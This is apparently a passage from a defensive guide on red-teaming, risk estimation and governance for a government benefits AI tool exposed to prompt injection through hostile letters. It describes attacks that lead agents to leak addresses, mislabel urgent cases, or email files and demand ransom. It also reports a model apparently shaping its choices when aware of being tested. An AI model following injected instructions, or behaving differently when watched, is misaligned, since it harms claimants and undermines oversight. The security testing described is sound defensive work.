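Testing begins with a list of harms, each worded so that two people would agree on whether it had happened. For the benefits tool, the list might include a file labeled "routine" that contains a court notice of eviction within 14 days, a summary that contains the claimant's address, a summary that omits a deadline, and any network traffic from the sandbox to an unlisted destination.

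The testers should report each harm separately, because an average can hide the worst one. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a test in which CAISI staff planted five kinds of malicious task in the data that an agent would read. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to such attacks. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the success rate and the damage varied widely between tasks. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and demand a ransom. This second task had a low success rate, but CAISI warns against dismissing it for that reason.

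Next, the department builds synthetic case files. Before any model reads a file, an experienced caseworker decides the correct label and the facts a summary must contain. The files come in pairs that differ only in one hostile letter, so testers can attribute a changed label to that letter. This is a practical version of the condition on judgement that Qu and colleagues set out. The files also need the features of real ones, such as poor scans, handwriting, several writers and, in some cases, hundreds of pages.

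Realism matters partly because a model may recognise a test from clues such as a claimant called "Test Person 7". *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in one set of behaviour tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's reviewing system judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts. Those were not prompt-injection tests, and cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

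The testers then try each control alone. With the detector switched off, they can see how often the model itself follows planted text. They should also replace the model with a small program that returns the worst answers they can devise, such as a summary full of addresses, a fifth label or a live link. Any answer that gets through would also get through if a letter fooled the real model completely. This test is one of the most informative because it doesn't depend on anyone's skill at writing such a letter.

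After that, they test the whole system, because controls can interfere with one another. They should also run many harmless files and count how many the system refuses or summarises badly.

### Letting the testers adapt

Testers should know how every control works, see the result of each attempt and revise the attack. CAISI measured how much this helps by writing new attacks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the UK's AI Security Institute. They developed the attacks on a random selection of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tested them on office tasks they had kept back. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the best new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target system.

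The benefits department should keep back some of its synthetic files in the same way. Otherwise its testers may only discover which wording works on the files they practised on. They should also record how many attempts they made and how long they spent, because a success rate is hard to interpret without those figures.

A department can start with Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a ready-made version of the benchmark for the UK government's open-source testing software. It doesn't include benefit files or urgency labels, so the department would have to add tests for the harms it is concerned about, as CAISI did for mass theft of user data and automated phishing.

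### Canaries in the test files

Every synthetic file should contain its own canaries, such as a telephone number, an email address and a street name that appear nowhere else. After each round of tests, staff search for the canaries everywhere text could persist, including logs, caches, crash reports and backups. They also watch the false mailbox for messages.

Suppose test file 12 gives the claimant's address as an invented street. If the street's name appears in the summary of file 13, some part of the system has kept text from one file to the next. If it appears in a crash report, the setting that should exclude file content has failed. Each file has new canaries in each round, so a match identifies the file and the date, and usually the route. Dragos used the same principle to trace leaks from commercial AI services.

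Staff should set off each alarm once on purpose, since an untested alarm may be broken. Searching the outputs for exact text misses anything the model has reworded, such as a diagnosis, so a person still has to read a sample of them.

The department repeats the tests after every change to the model, the system prompt, the parser, the detector or a supplier's settings. Repeating old attacks shows only whether earlier faults have returned, so the department also needs new attacks to find any faults the change has created. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes repeating attacks from earlier testing periods and running new rounds of automated ones to test whether users can get round the rules of its GPT-6 Astra model.

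### What two public contests found

No department could test on the scale of the public contests run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. It organised one with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Antares's *Actual Status of AI Agents' Safety* reports that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and that nearly all the agents failed within 10 to 100 attempts.

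A later contest concentrated on indirect injection and also tested whether an attacker could hijack an agent without the user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. Its authors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, CAISI and the UK institute.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants found at least one successful attack against every model. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and the more capable models were not always more robust. A department therefore has good reason to compare models' robustness to attack before buying one.

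### Results for current models

AI companies now publish some injection test results in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) is one of the most detailed recent examples.

Gray Swan built a benchmark from its contests, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had worked well across models. An attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with 15 attempts. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% with 15 attempts, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 failed mostly in scenarios where it controlled a computer screen, and no attack succeeded in scenarios where it called software tools.

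These attacks were fixed in advance. Anthropic also reports tests with attacking software that Gray Swan had trained on the same coding and screen-control scenarios used in the tests. In a separate browser test, the attacks were first developed against an older Claude model.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
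| Same, with an injection detector | 200 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Same, with an injection detector | 200 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer screen | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Same, with a detector and a filter on actions | 10 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

When Anthropic's cybersecurity filter flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answers it instead of Fable 5.1. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. Some attacks succeeded on those requests, but none succeeded on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered. Letters about rent would seldom set off a cybersecurity filter, but the department's test log should still record which model produced each answer.

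Anthropic regards these coding tests as deliberately generous to the attacker. Real attackers usually can't practise on the target or make 200 attempts unnoticed. These limits apply to a former partner who posts one letter, but they apply less to someone who knows which model the department uses, because that person can test drafts privately on the public version.

The figures describe only the version tested. A department considering Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), should use the results for that version. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its safety overview gives no rate. A buyer can't use that statement to estimate the risk from GPT-6 Astra, let alone from the later GPT-6.2 Astra or a rival such as Gemini 4.

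### Why the percentages can't be compared directly

In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Claude Opus 5's attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark as 2.0% after 15 attempts. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts. The benchmark reported in September had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the test setup passed some requests to an older model, so the higher figure alone doesn't show that Opus 5 had become less safe.

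The kind of work the model does matters at least as much. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in a restricted coding test, but in a test of screen control, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt.

The result also depends on whether testers count attempts or scenarios. With the detector on, the first coding attacker succeeded in 2.05% of attempts against Fable 5.1, but at least once in 45% of scenarios. The level of protection also varies between models. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without their special defences against injection, while Anthropic understands that rival models ran with whatever extra safeguards, if any, their makers include in the public versions.

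The benchmark also counts actions such as stealing data, destroying files and making payments, so its results would not show whether a soothing letter could lead the system to label an urgent case "routine". Published results can help a department choose which models to try, but the department has to measure this kind of mislabelling on its own files.

### From one letter to a year of letters

Suppose the department's tests suggest that a hostile letter has a 1% chance of getting past every control. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

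1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At the 20 hostile files a year assumed earlier, the department has an 18% chance of at least one successful attack each year.

Real attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for that older model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates after ten and 100 would have been about 38% and 99%. They were lower probably because some attacks almost never work on a given task, however often someone repeats them. Repetition still helps the attacker, because a model's answer varies from run to run. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each of its five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.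 An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts.

Dependence can also concentrate the harm. Suppose 20 claimants copy the same letter from an online forum, and the letter has a 1% chance of working. If it works, it may work in all 20 files. The expected number of successes is still 0.2 a year, the same as for 20 unrelated letters, but there is now a 1% chance of 20 false labels rather than an 18% chance of at least one, and usually only one.

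### What a test with no failures can prove

If the true failure rate were 1%, testers would still see no failures in 300 trials about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A clean run of 300 therefore supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 1%. It doesn't support a claim that the rate is zero. For n trials without a failure, the upper limit is roughly

p ≤ 3 / n.

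If the system reads 20 hostile files a year, the annual chance of a successful attack could be as high as 18% even if the controls hold in all 300 trials. The testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to lower the limit on p to 0.1%. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

The trials also have to be independent and representative of the attacks the department will face, which is much harder to arrange than a large number of trials. Three hundred small variations on one letter may amount to little more than one trial. In Anthropic's browser test, no attack succeeded in 1,100 attempts with the safeguards on, but these were ten attempts on each of 110 scenarios. The limit would be near 0.3% if each attempt counted as a separate trial. Counting each scenario as one trial gives a limit of 2.7% on the chance that at least one of ten attempts works.

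The 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself would give a limit of about 0.1%. They were not a random sample, because the cybersecurity filter selected which requests reached the model, so the limit does not cover the requests that the filter sent elsewhere.

### Layers that fail together

A hostile letter may have to get past a detector, the model's own training and an output check. If each lets through 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, the three together let through

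0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

If all three fail on exactly the same letters, they let through 10%, and the second and third layers add nothing.

Layers that rely on similar models often fail together. The models may have learned from much the same text and follow instructions in similar ways. The detector could miss a politely worded instruction, the summariser could follow it, and the checker could then miss it too. Gray Swan's contests provide some evidence of this. CAISI reports that certain families of attack worked across many models and scenarios, possibly because the models share weaknesses. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* puts the share of attacks that also work on other models at 15% to 50%. If each further layer failed on half the letters that got past the one before, the three layers would let through 2.5%, 25 times the figure for layers that fail independently.

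Anthropic's coding results point the same way. Under the stronger attacker, adding the detector cut the success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, leaving about a fifth of the successes. Against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, it cut the rate from 19.47% to 15.76%, leaving about four-fifths. Sonnet 5 resisted most attacks on its own, but the detector apparently missed most of those that succeeded against it. Applying the reduction measured with Opus 5 to Sonnet 5's 19.47% would have predicted a rate of about 4%. The detector may work differently with each model, so this evidence is only suggestive.

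CAISI also found that attacks that beat a robust model were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. A small, cheap model that checks a stronger one's work may therefore add little protection against letters containing attacks that beat the stronger model.

Using models from different companies should help somewhat. Controls written in ordinary code help more, because a network block fails for reasons unrelated to the wording of a letter. Even so, a single administrator's mistake can disable several different kinds of control, and staff under pressure may switch off more than one. The department should measure how often the whole chain of controls fails, and treat the product of the separate failure rates as the most optimistic estimate.

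### Combining likelihood with harm

The size of a leak depends on how many records a successful attack can reach. Suppose there are 20 hostile files a year and each successful attack exposes every record the component can access. The expected number of records exposed in a year is then as follows.

| Design | Chance that a hostile file succeeds | Records within reach | Expected records exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
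| Component can open every file | 1% | 50,000 | About 9,100 |
| Same, with controls ten times better at stopping attacks | 0.1% | 50,000 | About 990 |
| One file per call | 1% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Component can open every file; new attack | 50% | 50,000 | Practically all 50,000 |
| One file per call; new attack | 50% | 1 | 10 |

Limiting each call to one file reduces the expected loss far more than a tenfold improvement in the detector would. Even if every hostile letter succeeded, the department would lose at most 20 files, so the estimate no longer depends on guessing how good attackers are. The limit is also more dependable because an assessor can test it directly, whereas the detector's success rate changes whenever someone writes a better attack. The limit can still fail if it is set wrongly, as the overly broad default role in AWS's starter kit showed, so the assessor has to repeat the test.

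Files also differ in sensitivity. Suppose that 200 of the 50,000 belong to claimants in hiding, and officials judge a leak of one to be 100 times as serious as a leak of an ordinary file. If attacks were random, those 200 files, 0.4% of the total, would account for 29% of the weighted harm. The true share is probably higher, because a violent former partner would look for a particular file. Summarising these files by hand removes that part of the risk from the tool. The weight of 100 is a judgement, and the department should record who made it.

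Fast detection matters most when a leak is ongoing. If an intruder is copying each file as the model reads it, finding the theft after a week instead of three months cuts the loss from 12,500 files to about 1,000. False labels have to be found much sooner, because a monthly review comes too late for a claimant who faces eviction in six days.

Restricting access does little to prevent false labels, because a hostile letter can cause one without the system having access to any file but the one containing the letter. The safeguard against false labels is an official's confirmation, which is less dependable than an access limit, so the department needs to include its reviewers' measured error rate in the risk estimate.

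### What the estimate leaves out

The calculations assume that future attacks resemble those in the tests. Before CAISI wrote its new attacks, an assessor could have reported an 11% success rate in good faith, but the new attacks succeeded seven times as often. Running more trials with the old attacks would not have corrected this error. The department can only show how the result changes under worse assumptions, as the 50% rows in the table do, and revise the estimate when researchers publish new attacks.

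An annual average is also reliable only if attacks arrive at random, but attackers can choose when to attack. They may wait for a model update, a holiday backlog in which officials confirm labels hurriedly, or the days after an attack is published and before it is fixed. Suppose that a new method works half the time for two weeks, and that the usual 1% success rate applies for the rest of the year. If the 20 hostile letters arrive evenly, about one falls in those two weeks, and the chance of at least one success in the year is roughly 59%. If five of the senders have heard about the method and their letters arrive during those two weeks, the chance is 97%. With one file per call, five successes would still expose only five files.

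## Recording and accepting the remaining risk

An 18% chance each year of at least one successful attack may be tolerable for a tool that sorts changes of address, but not for one that reads the files of people in hiding. Tests can provide this figure, but an official has to decide whether to accept the risk and has to record the reasons.

### Who can accept the risk

A British government project normally has a senior responsible owner. Guidance for the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), a template for telling the public about AI tools, describes the owner as the person accountable for the tool, ideally for its everyday use as well as its technical delivery. For the benefits tool, that would be the director of the benefits service, who is responsible when claimants wait too long and can hire more reviewers or stop the tool. The supplier and the developers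 can estimate the risk but shouldn't accept it, because they have an interest in launching the tool.

DWP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy*, updated in April 2026, divides approval and risk assessment among several bodies. Staff need explicit approval from a governance board before giving an AI tool personal data or anything marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. The Digital Design Authority approves new tools and their uses, the AI Delivery Board gives formal sign-off, and other teams assess the security risks. Approval for a pilot may not cover a wider launch. The policy doesn't specify which official accepts the remaining risk, so the risk register should include that official's name.

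The owner can't waive legal requirements. A data protection impact assessment is a formal study of the risks a project poses to people. If the assessment still shows a high risk after all the controls, the department must consult the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, before starting the project.

Before signing the paper that accepts the remaining risk, the owner should see what the tool can read and send, the test results for each harm with their margins of error, and estimates of the harm in an average year and in the worst plausible year. A rating such as "medium" is too vague, because one assessor may mean a 1% chance and another 40%. The paper should state separately what the department has tested and what a supplier has only promised, and estimate what claimants would lose without the tool. Assessors who disagree should be able to record their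 objections in it. The acceptance should expire on a fixed date, so that continuing to use the tool requires a new decision.

### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) contains 13 principles for developers and operators. The code is voluntary, so its "shall" requirements apply only to organisations that choose to follow it. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. The specification became a full European standard, EN 304 223, that December. The standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has almost the same requirements as the code.

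European standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard nationally and withdraw any conflicting national standards. That deadline doesn't apply to government departments, which have to follow the standard only if a law or contract requires it. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents the standard as a way to support the cybersecurity provisions of the EU's AI Act.

Both documents mention indirect prompt injection in their introductions. Their numbered requirements don't name it, but they do require systems to withstand hostile and unexpected inputs. Neither document requires a sandbox or a network block for a running system. They are more helpful on human checks, requiring an organisation that relies on human oversight to control a risk to build and verify the technical measures that support that oversight. For the benefits tool, this would mean measuring whether the confirmation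 screen helps officials notice a wrong label. Both also warn that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" despite controls.

### NIST's overlays and California's form

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls for federal agencies. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system. NIST plans overlays for five AI uses. It renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

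In early December 2026, the page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* offered only a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI, which NIST released in January 2026 for discussion before a first public draft. Of the uses NIST plans to cover, language-model assistants are the closest to the benefits tool, but the page had no draft overlay for them. Neither document is binding, but federal agencies must still apply the ordinary SP 800-53 controls.

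California's state bodies must complete the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), form SIMM 5305-F, for every generative AI system they buy, renew or build, and for free tools if staff enter state data. The overall risk level is the highest of three ratings, which cover the damage a security breach could do, the type of data and the use. A system that summarises ordinary text can count as low risk, but one that reads confidential or personal data is high risk.

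The body's chief information officer and information security officer sign the first part. If the risk is moderate or high, their counterparts at the parent agency sign a second part, which lists mandatory safeguards. All four signatories are technology or security officials who can judge a network block, but the head of the benefits service would know better how much harm a wrong label would do.

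| | UK code and ETSI standard | California's mandatory safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Give the system only the permissions it needs, and assess their risk | Protect data from exposure to the internet; keep cloud data in the United States |
| Retention | Tell users how the system stores their data; delete data securely when the system closes | Opt out of data collection for training commercial models |
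| Validation | Check and clean inputs when designing the model; make outputs easy for people to assess (recommended) | Have a person verify that outputs are accurate |
| Testing | Test security before launch; use independent testers (recommended) | No specific security test, but owners must explain how they will check whether the risk level has changed |

Neither column sets a deadline for deleting prompts. California's form lists running tools without an internet connection and choosing suppliers with clear non-retention policies only as sample safeguards. The mandatory list doesn't mention prompt injection.

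### Four published transparency records

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires central government bodies to publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions about people or interacts directly with the public. The requirement begins at the pilot stage. The benefits tool would need a record because it sorts claimants' cases and summarises what they submit.

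The four records below came from keyword searches for tools that read personal or sensitive text. They are a convenience sample, so they can't show how common any omission is in other records. Two are DWP's, for its letter scanner and its urgent-message tool. The third, ICO's *ICE 360 Case Creation Automation*, covers a system that uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to read emailed complaints and fill in new case records. The fourth, the Public Sector Fraud Authority's *Fraud Risk Assessment Accelerator*, covers a tool that uses GPT-5.2 to draft assessments of how people might defraud a government scheme. The tool's documents are sensitive but aren't supposed to contain personal data.

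| Record | Isolation | Storage | Validation | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWP, letter scanner | No internet connection | Deletes the data used to classify letters | Redacts letters; returns only themes and document numbers | Reports "no key risk" of any kind |
| DWP, urgent messages | Secure environment with access by role | Keeps data after a claim closes, under its retention policy | Staff review messages and can remove flags | Refers to an impact assessment that covers sharing and access |
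| ICO, new cases | Private connections from permitted addresses | Gives no retention period for the supplier | Output must fit a fixed format; staff review each new case | Warns that a case linked to the wrong contact could send messages to the wrong person |
| Public Sector Fraud Authority, draft assessments | Secure hosting with user login | Deletes uploads after each run and results after an hour | Checks file types and corruption; redacts personal data | Lists personal data in inputs and outputs as a risk |

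None of the four records mentions a sandbox by name, prompt injection or a test with hostile text. The records have no heading for such tests, so the omission doesn't prove that nobody ran one.

The omission matters most for the two GPT systems. DWP's message tool adds up weights for words and phrases, so it can't follow a planted instruction, although a claimant could still use alarming words to get a faster reply. According to DWP, 15.3% of the messages the tool flagged in 2024 were urgent, and it caught 79.7% of all urgent messages. It therefore raised more than five false alarms for each urgent message it flagged, which DWP expects when urgent messages are so rare.

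The fraud authority's record is the most detailed about how data moves. Its redaction software is a cloud service, so the service receives the text with names still in it. The record gives no separate retention period for the service.

### How much security detail to publish

A department may omit from its record anything it could withhold under freedom of information law. The UK government advises giving a broader description where possible, and omitting a whole record only in rare cases, such as when the tool's existence is secret. For example, the ICO described the main parts of its system and said that more detail might create security risks.

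Secrecy helps against some attackers, such as a claimant who would otherwise test drafts of a letter against the department's detector. Publishing a fault before engineers have fixed it is also dangerous. California treats every completed risk form as confidential.

But the UK government also calls obscurity "a weak cyber security defence". It warns in its guidance that if the ordinary contents of a transparency record would put a tool at risk, the tool very probably has faults that need fixing anyway. Publication also lets outsiders notice mistakes the department has missed. For example, Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* objects that the Home Office's summaries may leave out facts relevant to a claim. People can raise such an objection only if they know the tool exists and roughly what it does.

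Officials can also withhold far more than security requires. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against such systems, complains that officials treated the extent of bias and even the programming languages they used as too sensitive to release. In ICO's *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)* (2025), the regulator ruled that DWP could not withhold information about AI tools on the ground that it planned to publish it later.

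The benefits department should publish the controls that still work when an attacker knows about them, such as processing one file per call, blocking internet access and having a person confirm labels. It should also say whether it tested the tool with hostile letters and summarise the results. It can withhold the detector's name and threshold, the letters that succeeded and any fault it has not yet fixed. It should set a date to review each of these exclusions, because information withheld temporarily may otherwise stay secret permanently.

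### A risk-register entry for the benefits tool

A risk register lists what could go wrong and who is responsible for each risk. The example entry below has two parts because a letter that exposes an address needs different controls from one that hides an eviction. The test results are invented.

| | Private details leak | Urgent case gets a "routine" label |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A letter makes the model copy a secret address into the summary, which then reaches someone not entitled to it | A letter makes the model play down an eviction or medical emergency |
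| Controls | One file per call; no internet route; plain text; address scan; no files of claimants in hiding | An official confirms each label; a program sends low-priority files with court notices or hospital letters for full reading |
| Evidence | No address in the summary in 300 tests with hostile letters; no unlisted network traffic | Label wrongly changed in 12 of 300 tests; reviewers caught 70 of 100 such errors |
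| Remaining likelihood | At most about 18% a year, if 20 hostile letters arrive | About 21% a year on the same assumption; 43% on a pessimistic reading |
| Impact | One claimant's details per successful letter; possible physical danger | A claimant may lose a home or go without urgent help |
| Owner | Director of the benefits service | Director of the benefits service |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, and before any model change | 1 March 2027, and before any model change |
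| Switch off if | A canary appears outside its own test file; the component contacts an unlisted address; a summary exposes a claimant; the supplier reports a breach | A hostile letter delays an urgent case; reviewers miss more than half of planted errors; the model changes without notice |

The likelihood in the second column comes from multiplying two rates. Hostile letters changed 4% of labels and reviewers missed 30% of those errors, so about 1.2% of hostile letters would succeed. Over 20 letters, that gives a 21% chance of at least one success. The pessimistic figure uses the unfavourable end of the 95% margin for each rate. Tests of reviewers must use errors caused by hostile letters, because those letters may distort the summary too.

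The program that picks out court notices and hospital letters should lower the figure, but the department hasn't measured by how much, so the estimate doesn't include any reduction from it.

Ordinary mistakes need their own entry and a share of the department's effort, because they may well do more harm than attacks. Suppose the model wrongly labels 100 urgent cases as routine each year with no attacker involved, and reviewers catch 70. Then 30 claimants a year would wait too long, compared with about one every four years because of a hostile letter.

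The owner has to agree the switch-off conditions before launch, when nobody is under pressure to keep the tool running. Any duty manager should be able to stop the dispatcher without asking permission, but only the owner should be able to restart it. While it is stopped, cases would keep their normal places in the queue, and the department needs a plan for finding the staff to read every file by hand, which would take about 67 hours of staff time a day. California's form requires services to continue at the same level if the AI system fails.

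### Monitoring the tool and responding to a leak

ETSI's standard requires operators to log what the system and its users do, and recommends analysing the logs for unusual behaviour. For the benefits tool, useful signals include blocked network connections, failed output checks, identical letters in unrelated files, and the share of labels that officials change. A sudden fall in that share may mean the model has improved or officials have stopped checking the labels.

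Tracking the weekly number of urgent labels can also help detect a faulty update, but it will not reveal a single attack. If 10% of 1,000 weekly files are normally urgent, the total will often vary between about 80 and 120 by chance. A faulty update that cut the total to 60 would be noticeable, but twenty hostile letters spread over a year would be too few to distinguish from that variation.

If staff suspect a leak, they should act in this order:

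1. Stop the dispatcher, cancel the component's keys and suspend automatic deletion of the logs.
2. Use the logs to list the files that the component handled during the suspect period.
3. Contact anyone who could be in physical danger, even if the investigation has only just begun.
4. Tell the security and data protection teams, the owner and any affected supplier.
5. Find the control that failed, repair it, and repeat the tests before asking the owner to restart the tool.

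Under DWP's policy, attempted and suspected breaches count as security incidents, and staff must report them as soon as possible. Suppliers must report them to their contract managers as well.

Under British data protection law, an organisation must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the risk to the people affected is high, the organisation must also tell them without undue delay. A supplier that processes the files must alert the department without undue delay. Because that phrase is vague, the contract should set a fixed limit, such as 24 hours.

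The 72-hour notification deadline doesn't help while nobody knows about the breach, as happened at the hosting companies in the Dragos study. The department therefore needs its own canaries to detect breaches, as well as a notification clause.

A false label may not count as a personal data breach if nobody has seen or altered data without permission. The department should still correct the label, look for other files containing the same letter, and tell the claimant if the error caused a delay.

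### When the supplier changes the model

Replacing the model invalidates much of the evidence in the register. The network block should work as before, but the 300 trials of hostile letters tested only the old model. ETSI (2026) similarly says that audits at a single point in time are "no longer sufficient" for AI systems that keep changing.

Two of the transparency records show that an assessment can predate the model in use. The ICO approved its data protection assessment on 26 March 2025, but the version of GPT-4.1 it now uses dates from 14 April. The Public Sector Fraud Authority approved its own on 4 March 2025 and found "no material residual risks", months before OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Neither record mentions a later assessment, though the bodies may have carried one out.

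The UK government's code requires organisations to rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use. It recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and offer customers early access for testing. DWP's policy requires new approval for a significant change in how staff use a tool, but a new model doing the same job might not count as one. The benefits department should therefore name model changes in its own rules.

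The contract should fix the model version and require notice of any change, including a change to a backup model that answers some requests. The department can then run the old and new models on the same synthetic files, including new attacks, and compare their labels, summaries and failures. If the supplier withdraws the old version before testing is complete, the dispatcher should stop sending files until the owner has seen the results and signed a new acceptance of the remaining risk.
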